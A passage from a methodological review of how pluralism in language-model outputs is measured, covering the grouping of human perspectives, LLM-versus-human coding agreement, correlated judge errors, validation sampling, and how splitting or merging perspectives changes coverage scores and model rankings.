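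Counting such people fits the purpose of the unweighted score, which is to protect minority views. A view held by one in 60 American adults would have millions of supporters. But a view has to be reasonable to belong in the Overton window, and one participant's votes do not show that it is. The participant may also be on their own because they misread a statement or voted carelessly.

When people vote on only a few statements each, they are more likely to be separated by chance. If two people each vote on ten statements drawn at random from 60, they will have an average of 1.7 statements in common (10 × 10/60), and about one pair in seven will have none. The real overlap was probably larger, since some people voted on more than ten statements and early participants had fewer to choose from. Still, many comparisons between participants must be based on only a few statements.

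The average silhouette score was 0.38, which the researchers interpret as moderate separation with some overlap between groups. Each question's score was the best of 270 runs, so part of it may be luck. To check, one could shuffle the votes on each statement among the people who voted on it and run the same search. If the shuffled votes produced similar scores, the groups would be no better separated than groups found in noise.

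Small and colleagues warn that their method, Polis, does not suit small consultations or narrow questions such as "Should we ban all guns?", whose answers vary along too few dimensions. OvertonBench has enough participants to meet their minimum of "dozens of people", but its political questions usually offer two options, such as stricter gun control or broad gun rights. Polis would report at most five groups for such a question.

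### Does the ranking survive other choices?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the rating a group had to give by lowering that threshold from 4 to 3.9, 3.8, 3.7 and 3.6. They compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The median was 0.64 on the full set, 0.84 on Model Slant and 0.93 on PRISM. Eight models form 28 pairs, so a tau of 0.64 means five pairs changed order.

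The researchers' description of the rankings as highly robust is fair for the two subsets and for the top three models on the full set, which stayed the same at every threshold. It overstates the stability of the rest of the full ranking, though many of those models have such similar scores that their order means little. The test did not include thresholds above 4.

The researchers report no comparable test for the number of groups. The correlation between the number of groups and coverage shows whether questions with more groups have lower scores, but not whether the models would rank in the same order if the *same* question had fewer groups. This would be easy to test by setting the minimum group size to three or five on every question, since the researchers have published their data.

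An earlier workshop version by Poole-Dayan and colleagues comes closest to such a test. It had 100 participants and 30 political questions, and it grouped people by which of three stances they chose (liberal, conservative or neutral). o4-mini came first, as it later did on the Model Slant questions with groups based on votes, so its lead on political questions does not seem to depend on very fine groups. But Gemma underperformed in the workshop version and came fourth of eight on Model Slant in the later one. The participants and the set of questions also changed, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the grouping.

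### Do the groups hold different views?

The main evidence that the groups are meaningful is how their members voted on each other's statements. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements by members of their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements by outsiders, the figures were 49% and 38%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the groups represent distinct viewpoints.

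However, the algorithm had formed the groups from the same votes. An algorithm that groups people who vote alike will tend to produce groups whose members agree, even if the votes are partly random. The result is not completely circular, because the algorithm did not use information about who wrote each statement, so it could have produced groups that consistently rejected their own members' statements. A more convincing test would form the groups from some of the votes and check them against the rest.

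The 85% figure also leaves out groups of one, which have no other members to vote on, so it gives no evidence about the groups whose status is most doubtful.

Approval of 49% between groups is high for groups that are supposed to hold distinct views. The researchers suggest that the clustering may have picked up subtle differences between people who agree on much else. The algorithm may instead have oversplit, separating people who hold the same view but voted on different statements. It is impossible to tell which from the average, because it combines pairs of opposed groups with pairs of similar ones. Approval rates for each pair would help, since two groups that accept nearly all of each other's statements are good candidates for merging.

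People can also vote alike for different reasons. Someone who wants to ban cars so that everyone can enjoy the centre and someone who wants to keep outsiders away may both agree that cars should be banned, that the streets are too noisy and that shops would survive. Unless they also vote on a statement about outsiders, their votes will put them in the same group. Polis asks for statements of at most 140 characters that each express a single idea, while OvertonBench's statements are up to 300 characters long and often combine a position with a reason. If someone agrees with "Ban cars, because the air will get cleaner", the vote does not show whether they care about the air or only want the ban.

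The ratings can reveal some of these differences, because participants judge whether a response represents their perspective, including their reasons. But averaging the ratings can hide them. If seven members of a group care about clean air and rate a response 5, while three care about pedestrian deaths and rate it 2, the average is 4.1 and the response counts as covering the whole group.

Groups based on votes also don't necessarily produce the summary of a debate that people feel represents them best. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which participants saw either a Polis summary or one produced by other methods. They felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The trial compared summaries, not the groups themselves, but it casts doubt on the idea that relying on people's votes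 is enough to represent them fairly.

OvertonBench's participants explained their views in writing before they voted, so researchers could check how closely the votes match the reasons. Coders could label the reasons in each answer without knowing which group the participant was in. If members of one group gave several unrelated reasons, the group would contain more than one perspective, when perspectives are defined by side and reason. If two groups gave the same reasons for the same position, the clustering would probably have split one perspective in two.

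## How closely do machines agree with people when they code and count perspectives?

Coding thousands of responses by hand is slow, so many evaluators give the work to language models. Capable models usually apply a clear codebook about as consistently as people do, but when models make their own groups, the results vary much more from one model to another. The main test of how well models count viewpoints covers only older models, which often counted too many.

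### Applying a given codebook

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no coding task, such as deciding whether a text contains moral rhetoric, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all PhD students, coded the texts independently. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, coded the same texts with the same instructions.

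| Tasks | Alpha among people | Alpha between people and each model |
|---|---|---|
| The seven on which people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| The seven on which people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The ranges leave out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse. The other 12 models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and better than 165 crowd workers did on a subset of the texts.

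Matching people is a weak test when people disagree this much. Even the average alpha of 0.61 is below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. Rare labels explain part of the low alpha, since on four tasks people agreed on more than 85% of the texts but alpha was below 0.45. The coders also had no training or practice round. A trained team would probably agree more, and the models might not match that level of agreement.

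Models and people had trouble with the same texts. When three people split two to one on a yes-or-no question about a text, the models gave the majority's answer only about two thirds of the time. The models also disagreed with each other about three times as much on these texts as on those where people were unanimous.

This suggests that unclear texts or instructions cause much of the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by rewriting one codebook with clearer definitions, exclusion rules and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with people reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models got worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions. It therefore makes sense to check the codebook before replacing a model that disagrees with people.

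Marston and colleagues tested a codebook with nine categories on 150 invented interviews in which refugees describe what their camp lacks. Coders chose each speaker's main need, such as food, physical safety or fair treatment. Two experienced people coded the interviews with an alpha of 0.938, and a lead researcher settled their few disagreements to produce the answer key. The researchers then compared 46 configurations of 20 models with this key. Each configuration coded every interview seven times, and they used its most common answer for the comparison.

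| Alpha with the human key | Number of configurations |
|---|---|
| 0.80 or more (reliable) | 32 |
| 0.67 to 0.79 (tentative) | 6 |
| Below 0.67 (unreliable) | 8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest alpha, 0.922, and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest, 0.169. Settings also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.651 when it answered directly and 0.838 when it could reason first.

These conditions favoured the models, because Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the interviews from outlines that specified a main need, and real interviews are rarely so orderly. However, having to choose a single need made the test harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning matched the key 86.2% of the time, and in another 13.4% of cases it chose a different need that the speaker had also presented as important. Many of these errors might disappear if coders could assign several codes, as they should when counting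 perspectives.

Models can do poorly on categories that people code consistently. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models on identifying synchronised activities in ethnographic texts. People agreed almost perfectly on whether a text described synchronised singing (a kappa of 0.92), but the models' average F1 was 0.57. This was their best result on any feature, so the success with political texts and invented interviews does not carry over to every subject.

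An agreement score also doesn't show whether a model assigns too many codes or too few. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, kappa was 0.55 between a person and a model and 0.49 between two people, but the model applied codes more freely and produced higher counts. The person had seen the model's labels before coding, which may have raised the person-model kappa. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model assigned an average of 2.33 codes to each interview segment, compared with 1.85 for a human coder.

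Extra codes can directly inflate coverage, so all the systems in a comparison need the same coder or the same mixture of coders.

### Making their own groups

In Bergmann and colleagues' analysis of a doctoral survey, five people and GPT-5.4 separately coded 903 answers to six questions. Agreement between the people and the model, measured by the adjusted Rand index, averaged 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes.

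Only one person coded each question, so neither these figures nor the researchers' 0.68 for human consistency measures how well two people would have agreed.

The index also varied widely between questions. For codes, it was 0.35 for the question about how to improve students' finances and 0.85 for the question about whether they had anything else to add. The finance question had 199 answers and the other had 55, but both count equally in the average. Weighting by the number of answers lowers the average index for codes from 0.61 to 0.56.

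After seeing the model's results, all five people, including the one who coded the finance question, said that its codes reflected their own categories. The low index for that question may therefore reflect a difference in level of detail, which would still change a perspective count.

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such differences can be. The study used 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about what shops must stock to accept food benefits. Four models labelled each comment's stance and named its main argument in one or two words, using five versions of the instructions. In a separate test, the models chose the argument from an expert list of 17 categories. The researchers measured accuracy against 150 comments they had labelled themselves.

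| Model | Stance accuracy | Average number of themes | Range across the five prompts | Theme accuracy with the expert list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 | 196–288 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 | 204–274 | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 | 122–190 | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 | 122–145 | 41% |

The models were almost equally good at stance, but GPT-5.4 found 73% more themes than Mistral Medium. Mistral had the highest accuracy on stance, so anyone who checked only stance labels would have favoured the model that was worst at identifying themes.

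The count of 237 themes overstates the number of different arguments in the comments because it treats every differently worded label as a theme, so "healthy access" and "healthy food access" are separate. This is oversplitting, though nobody had asked the models to merge their labels. Even after Najera and colleagues grouped similar labels by their embeddings, all four models agreed on the group for only 1.4% of comments. With the expert list, all four agreed on 29.9%. Many comments make several points, so some of the remaining disagreement may be over which point is the main one.

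Models can also struggle to maintain a codebook as it grows. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, researchers had a model read survey answers one at a time and keep its own list of codes. The early codes were useful, but as the model read more, the codes became too broad or duplicated each other, and it rarely corrected them. The researchers switched to a codebook that people had adapted from existing research.

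### Counting viewpoints

*PERSPECTRA* tests counting directly. It uses 762 opinions from the debate site Kialo, each of which GPT-4o rewrote five times, borrowing style and details from related Reddit comments. This produced 3,810 passages of about 100 words each. Each of the 500 counting questions joins several passages on one topic and asks how many distinct opinions they contain. The correct answer is the number of Kialo opinions the passages came from.

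The last column below divides the mean error by the share of wrong answers, to show how far off the wrong counts were.

| Counter | Exact count | Mean error | Mean error when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 | 1.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0% | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 3.17 | 3.4 |

Of the 12 models, QwQ-32B gave the exact count most often, but people did so clearly more often. QwQ-32B and GPT-4o-mini had slightly smaller mean errors than people, because people were further off when they were wrong. The researchers write that people beat every model by a clear margin, which is true only of exact counts.

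All 12 models failed on the same 47 questions. Of their 564 answers, 71.5% were too high, 24.6% were too low and the rest were invalid. The researchers conclude that models mistake differences in wording for differences of opinion. These percentages describe only the hardest questions, so they may not apply to the models' other mistakes.

In one further test, models matched passages to listed opinions. All of them found the right side more often than the right opinion, and the gap was widest for a small DeepSeek model (89.4% against 66.0%). In a second, models had to say which side most of a paragraph's passages took. People were right 85.6% of the time, and the best model, GPT-4o, was right 76.4% of the time. In 20 of the 34 questions that every model failed, the text conceded a point before rebutting it. Some passages about cannabis, for example, mentioned health risks or high taxes before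 arguing for legalisation.

#### Is the answer key right?

If people give the expected count less than half the time, the answer key may be part of the problem. One question the researchers use to illustrate oversplitting has eight passages about schools and mental health. According to the key, the passages express four opinions, and four of them express the same one, that pressure to conform harms students. But one of those four also describes a mother's fear that teachers would stereotype her child as less capable, and another describes bullying so bad that a girl moved to online schooling. A reader could reasonably count the stereotyping as a fifth opinion.

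Such additions are predictable because GPT-4o had instructions to expand each opinion using a Reddit comment. The key records the opinion each passage started from, but the finished passage may contain others. People checked 100 passages and rated them an average of 4.92 out of 5 for fidelity to the original opinion and 4.87 for the relevance of the added material, but a passage can score well on both and still include a second opinion.

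The instructions for models are also ambiguous because they define an opinion as "a unique core stance". Someone who takes "stance" to mean a side would count two opinions in any paragraph with arguments for and against, however many reasons it gives.

The 44% therefore measures how often people reproduce Kialo's divisions, not how well they can count opinions. A better test would have several people count the opinions in the same paragraphs and mark the sentences that express each one. If they agreed with each other but not with the key, the key would need correcting, but if they disagreed, no single count would be a fair standard for models.

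The models in this test date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. Newer models would probably do better on paragraphs where the answer key is correct. The closest recent evidence is the public comment study, in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced many near-duplicate themes. But the models in that study named arguments one comment at a time, while a model counting the opinions in a paragraph can compare all the passages at once.

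### Why agreement can mislead

Several models that give the same label may all be making the same mistake. If *k* coders' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the coders provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence entails another, a test some evaluators also use to match responses to perspectives. Each pair of sentences had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent coders. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Even when all nine gave the same label, that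 label was wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these "errors" are defensible minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about. This makes the result more troubling for pluralism scores, because if the models all lean towards one reading of an ambiguous sentence, adding models will make that reading look better supported than it is.

More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4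 independent judges.

Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A more varied panel can therefore reveal more uncertainty without giving better labels.

Models may also agree with each other more than people do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that such agreement can hide real human disagreement about contested topics such as hate speech. But in the ethnographic study, the models agreed with each other less than people did. Agreement among models therefore cannot replace a comparison with people.

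Human labels can be wrong too. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed cases in which older models disagreed with a human answer key. The key was wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 apparent errors and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. The study did not check cases where the models and the key agreed, so it would have missed any mistakes they shared.

A closer match to the key also doesn't always mean a better code. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated codes that people and six small models had written for interview quotes and reviews. The experts often preferred human codes to model codes that matched the key more closely.

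#### Rare views and changing labels

As in the cycling forum, high overall agreement can hide failures on rare codes. Averaging over several codes makes these failures even harder to see.

Marston and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in models with a high overall alpha. GPT-oss-120b scored 0.876 overall but correctly coded fewer than 80% of the 19 interviews about discrimination. Models that were weak on this category tended to code the refused service, such as medical care, and miss the unfair treatment. In the car debate, a similar mistake would be to code "The bus driver won't let my wheelchair on" as a complaint about poor public transport.

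None of the 14 models examined closely was consistently good at using "Other" for needs outside the list. A model may instead put each new view in the nearest existing category, so an evaluator who relies on "Other" to find missing perspectives could think the reference set is complete when it isn't.

Changing the prompt can also change the labels. GPT-5.4's count of themes in the public comments ranged from 196 to 288 across five prompts for the same task. The researchers ran each prompt once per model, so some of the variation may be random. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes to the prompt affected labels more on texts that people also disagreed about. Developers update their models too, so an evaluator should record the exact version, date, settings and prompt, and repeat the validation if any of them changes.

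Labelling more text with a model does not remove these problems. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that 100 human labels were better than 100,000 model labels at preventing false findings. This is probably because a model that systematically over-assigns a code keeps doing so however much text it labels. For some models, the risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% when detecting humour to over 65% when classifying ideology and frames. The risk was unrelated to how well people agreed, so a model's labels need checking even when human agreement on a codebook is high.

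### What should a validation sample contain?

A validation sample is a set of texts that people code in order to check a model's labels. The evaluator first has to decide whose judgement the model should reproduce. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) points out that an expert's judgement, the judgement of a particular group of coders and the full range of readings are different targets. Three trained coders may be enough to check whether a model follows a codebook, but they are not enough to show how the public would interpret a response.

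The sample should include randomly chosen texts, because only these give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. It should also have extra examples of rare codes, "Other", conditional positions, sarcasm and concessions. Each system should have the same number of responses in the sample, with its name removed, so the evaluator can check whether the coder is more generous to some systems than to others.

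Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first code a small random sample and then concentrate on texts where models disagree, since these are the most likely to reveal unclear rules. People also need to code some texts on which all the models agree, because the models can all make the same mistake. Najera and colleagues included both kinds of text in a sample of 40 comments, balanced across four levels of agreement and two types of submission.

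At least two people should code each text independently, before they see any model's labels. In the study of public comments, one person labelled the 40 comments, then changed 21 of the labels after seeing what the models had written. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but the revised labels can no longer serve as an independent check.

Coders should also mark the words that support each code. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that disagreements over whole sentences were hard to interpret without knowing which expression each coder had in mind. For perspective counts, the marked words would show whether two coders found different views or divided the same passage differently.

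The sample must be large enough for each important code, which is difficult when a view is rare. Suppose a model finds the disabled-access objection in 100 of 2,000 responses. People check all 100 and confirm 90. They also check a random 190 of the other 1,900 and find two that the model missed.

| Model's label | Responses | Checked by people | Objection found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
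| Objection present | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Objection absent | 1,900 | 190 | 2 | 20 |

The model's precision is 90/100, or 0.90. Its estimated recall, the share of real objections that it found, is 90/110, or 0.82. If people had checked only the responses that the model labeled positive, they would not have found any of the objections it missed.

The recall figure is very uncertain because it depends on only two responses. A 95% confidence interval for the number of missed objections runs from about 2 to 71, which corresponds to recall between 0.56 and 0.97. Checking more of the 1,900 responses would narrow this range. Checking mainly responses with words such as "wheelchair" would find more missed objections, but the evaluator would have to weight the results to reflect how common such responses are.

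It also helps to divide the sample in two, so that the evaluator can use one part to improve the codebook and the prompt and keep the other for a final test. If the evaluator uses the same texts for both, the final score will be too high, because the mistakes made on those texts have already been corrected. The report on the final test should give results for each code, compare human-model agreement with agreement among people on the same texts, and count extra and missing codes separately.

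Some texts will remain ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating results twice, counting every ambiguous text as a "no" the first time and as a "yes" the second. If coverage is calculated this way, a response that clearly expresses four of eight perspectives and arguably expresses a fifth would score 0.50 or 0.63. A second response that clearly expresses six ranks higher in both calculations. If the second response instead clearly expresses four and arguably two more, the ranking depends on how the evaluator resolves the ambiguous cases.

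## How much does a pluralism score change when perspectives are split or merged?

A response's score depends on how finely the reference set divides statements, even if all coders agree on which statements the response makes. How finely they are divided can also determine which of two models ranks higher.

### Two models and three rankings

Suppose two models answer the question about banning cars. Model A gives one argument for a ban (S1, cleaner air), one against it (S5, shops lose customers) and the conditional position (S8, ban cars only once public transport is good enough). Model B gives all four arguments for a ban (S1 to S4) and one against it (S6, a ban cuts disabled people off). A response covers a group if it makes at least one of the group's statements.

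| Level | Groups | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | A |
| Theme | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 | Tie |
| Reason | 8 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 5/8 = 0.63 | B |

Model A's three statements belong to three different groups at every level, so its score falls only because the list gets longer. Model B's four arguments for a ban count as one group by stance, two by theme and four by reason.

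Of the 15 nested ways to divide the eight statements, Model A leads in three, the models tie in three, and Model B leads in nine. The ranking depends only on how finely the evaluator divides the case for a ban. Each model gives exactly one argument against a ban, so splitting the case against it makes the list longer without helping either model.

Even fixing the number of perspectives doesn't fix the ranking. Each of these lists has five perspectives.

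| Case for a ban | Case against a ban | Conditional | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | Three reasons | S8 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Two themes | Two themes | S8 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| S1, S2 and street life | One group | S8 | 3/5 | 4/5 |

An evaluator who reports only that the reference set has five perspectives therefore leaves out the information that determines which model wins.

### What one split does to a score

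Suppose a response covers *m* of *n* perspectives, so its coverage is *c* = *m*/*n*. If the evaluator then splits one perspective in two, the list grows to *n* + 1 items, but the number covered grows only if the response expresses both halves.

| What the response expresses | New coverage | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) | Rises by (1 − *c*)/(*n* + 1) |
| One half | *m*/(*n* + 1) | Falls by *c*/(*n* + 1) |
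| Neither half | *m*/(*n* + 1) | Falls by *c*/(*n* + 1) |

A response that covers three of five perspectives scores 0.60. Splitting one perspective into two changes the score to either 4/6 (0.67) or 3/6 (0.50). When a response covers *m* of *n* perspectives, merging two perspectives changes its coverage to (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) if it expresses both, and to *m*/(*n* − 1) otherwise.

Splitting or merging perspectives changes scores most when the list is short. If two responses have the same score but only one expresses both halves of a perspective that is later split, their scores differ by 1/(*n* + 1) after the split, where *n* is the original number of perspectives. The difference is 0.25 if the original list had three perspectives and 0.05 if it had 19.

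On a single question, a split adds at most one perspective to either model's count, so one split can turn a lead of one into a tie but can't reverse the order. Reversing a lead of *d* perspectives takes at least *d* + 1 splits. In the car example, Model A leads by one when the evaluator counts stances, and splitting the case for a ban into three groups (two splits) puts Model B ahead. But a single split can reverse the order of two models' averages over many questions if the gap between them is smaller than the change from adding one perspective on one question.

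If one response makes every statement that another makes, and some more, it can't score lower on coverage, because it covers at least as many groups however the evaluator draws them. The ranking of Models A and B can reverse because each makes statements that the other leaves out.

#### Weighted coverage

Weighted coverage, by contrast, can fall or stay the same when a group is split, but it can't rise, provided each person belongs to one group. Suppose a group with weight *w* splits into parts with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, where *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> = *w*. The total weight of the list doesn't change. A response that expresses both parts still scores *w*, one that expresses a single part scores only that part's weight, and one that expresses neither still scores nothing.

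For example, suppose the shares of residents who mainly hold S1 to S8 are 20%, 5%, 10%, 5%, 25%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Level | Model A, weighted | Model B, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Theme | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Reason | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Both scores fall as the list becomes finer. Model A leads at every level with these shares, but other shares could reverse the order. If two benchmarks report weighted coverage at different levels of detail, the coarser one will tend to make models look more pluralistic.

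These rules assume that one mention is enough to cover a group. If a judge instead requires a response to match a whole summary, such as "A ban harms disabled people and commuters", splitting that group would *help* a response that mentions only commuters.

#### Average ratings

OvertonBench counts a group as represented only if its members give a response an average rating of at least 4, so merging groups can raise or lower even the weighted score. If one group's average is 4.2 and another's is 3.5, merging them raises the score when their combined average is at least 4 and lowers it otherwise.

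| Size of group rating 4.2 | Size of group rating 3.5 | Weighted coverage apart | Average rating if merged | Weighted coverage if merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 4.025 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 3.675 | 0 |

When the satisfied group has 30 members, their ratings exceed the threshold by a total of 30 × 0.2 = 6 points. The ten dissatisfied people fall short by a total of 10 × 0.5 = 5 points, so the merged group passes. If the sizes are swapped, the surplus is 2 points and the shortfall is 15, so the merged group fails. Merging changes unweighted coverage from 0.5 to 1 in the first case and from 0.5 to 0 in the second, and in both cases the score no longer shows that ten people were on the other side of the threshold.

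OvertonBench's scores could therefore rise or fall with fewer groups than the 3 to 19 it found on its political questions.

### Book reviews and a reversed ranking

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* shows how far a ranking can change on real data. For each of 100 books on the review site Goodreads, a program clustered the sentences of 1,000 human reviews into aspects, then used k-means to sort whole reviews into five perspectives by their mix of aspects. Five small models from 2024 and 2025 also wrote reviews, and the researchers measured what share of the groups from the human reviews appeared at least once in the models' reviews.

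In one set-up, each prompt told the model to write as a different person. The results were as follows.

| Model | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |

The models' ranking by perspective coverage is the exact reverse of their ranking by aspect coverage. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since Llama and the smaller OLMo model differ by only 1.1 points in perspective coverage, while each model's coverage varied between books with a standard deviation of nearly 18 points. The difference between Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini is more convincing, but still less than one perspective per book. GPT-4.1 mini's reviews covered an average of 2.46 of the five perspectives, and Gemini's covered 1.64.

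The two columns differ in unit as well as granularity, because the unit changes from a sentence to a whole review. A model that makes all eight points about cars in every response covers all eight statements but only one *combination* of statements. Another model might write some responses only about clean air and others only about shops, which would cover fewer statements but more combinations. Gemini's results fit the first pattern, since its reviews together mention almost everything people mention but tend to combine those points in similar ways.

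So the reversal doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator only split or merged groups. A cleaner test would keep whole reviews as the unit, sort them into 3, 10 or 30 groups, and check whether the models' ranking changed.

The researchers tested whether the aspects were coherent by showing GPT-4.1 four sentences from one aspect and one from another, and asking it to find the odd one out. It was right 72% to 95% of the time, depending on how they chose the sentences, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the sentences in each group are related, but not that the groups are the right size. If the program had split an aspect about writing style into one about vocabulary and one about sentence length, each would probably still have passed. The test also covered only the aspects, not the perspectives, whose number the researchers chose themselves.

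Several of the study's conclusions hold for both aspects and perspectives. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, increased coverage of both for all five models. Asking models to write as different people increased both for every model except OLMo 2 1B, whose perspective coverage fell from 43.4% to 39.5%. With ordinary prompts, OLMo 2 1B had the highest coverage of both at either temperature. Comparisons of one model under different settings were therefore more stable in this study than comparisons between models.

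Human reviews kept out of the clustering covered 97.6% of the perspectives, while no model covered more than 51.6% in any set-up. This large gap supports the claim that the models' reviews were less varied than people's, at least when there are five perspectives.

### How close does a match have to be?

An evaluator can also leave human responses ungrouped and decide how close a model's response must be to count as a match. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) used this approach in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* for three creative tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They turned each response into an embedding and counted a human response as covered if at least one model response lay within a certain distance, or radius, of it.

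In an example from the paper, four people suggest using a rope to "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model's suggestions match three of the four human responses, so its coverage is 0.75. If an evaluator first merged the two lasso responses, the model would match two of three, and its coverage would be 0.67. Yang and colleagues' measure resembles weighted coverage because an idea counts more if more people suggest it.

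They set the radius to the median distance from a human response to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. They also measured how much of the human sample a second human sample of the same size covered. Dividing the model's coverage by this figure gives *relative coverage*, which is 1 if the model covers as much as people do.

They then repeated the calculation with narrower and wider radii. The table gives averages for five open models from 2024 and early 2025, each at two temperatures.

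| Radius (percentile of human distances) | Uses for a rope | Ten unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.205 | 0.273 | 0.355 |
| 50th (the main setting) | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.527 |
| 75th | 0.595 | 0.627 | 0.700 |
| 90th | 0.758 | 0.819 | 0.822 |

On the rope task, the same model responses cover about a fifth as much as people's at the narrowest radius and about three quarters as much at the widest. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because widening the radius can only add matches, and at a wide enough radius every response would match every other and relative coverage would be 1. A claim such as "models cover 40% as much as people" therefore can't be interpreted without the radius.

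The direction of the difference is much more stable. Average relative coverage stayed below 1 at every radius, with each of three embedding models, and with anything from the 5th to the 30th neighbour used to set the distance. Even at the widest radius in the table, the best combination of model and temperature reached 0.928 on the rope and word tasks and 0.856 on fan fiction. The choice of embedding model mattered less than the radius. On the rope task, average relative coverage ranged only from 0.336 to 0.396 across embedding models.

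The fan fiction result needs more caution because the comparison is less even. The models wrote complete stories of 200 to 250 words in response to a short prompt, while the human texts of that length came from a fan fiction archive and had no such prompt. The averages show that the models as a group scored lower than people, but not whether the ranking of individual models changed with the radius.

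#### Checking the radius against human judgement

Yang and colleagues tested whether responses matched at the median radius were similar. Two people and two language models judged pairs of responses without knowing which pairs the method had matched. The table shows how often they judged a human response and the nearest model response to be clearly similar.

| Task and question | Within the radius | Outside the radius |
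|---|---|---|
| Rope: is it the same use? | 77% | 23% |
| Fan fiction: is it the same theme? | 52% | 32% |
| Fan fiction: is it the same event? | 32% | 11% |

The median radius separates one use of the rope from another reasonably well, though imperfectly, but many of the fan fiction matches share neither a theme nor an event. The same percentile can therefore represent quite different levels of detail on different tasks, so comparing relative coverage between the columns of the radius table would be misleading.

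The researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of near and far pairs on each side of the boundary, so the percentages are not overall error rates. The judges also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. Still, this kind of check is a better basis for choosing a radius than a convention about percentiles. An evaluator could collect judgements at several distances and stop widening the radius when people no longer consider most of the newly added pairs to be the same idea.

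### Two clusters or 42?

A dispute about whether language models give similar answers shows how much the number of groups can depend on the method. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that answers to open-ended requests are strikingly similar, both within one model and across different models. In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The researchers plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map and saw two main clusters, one for "time is a river" and one for "time is a weaver". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that "only two dominant clusters emerged".

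Jiang and colleagues have more evidence than this map. They collected responses to 100 open-ended requests, and in 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who repeatedly read such similar text will start to think more alike.

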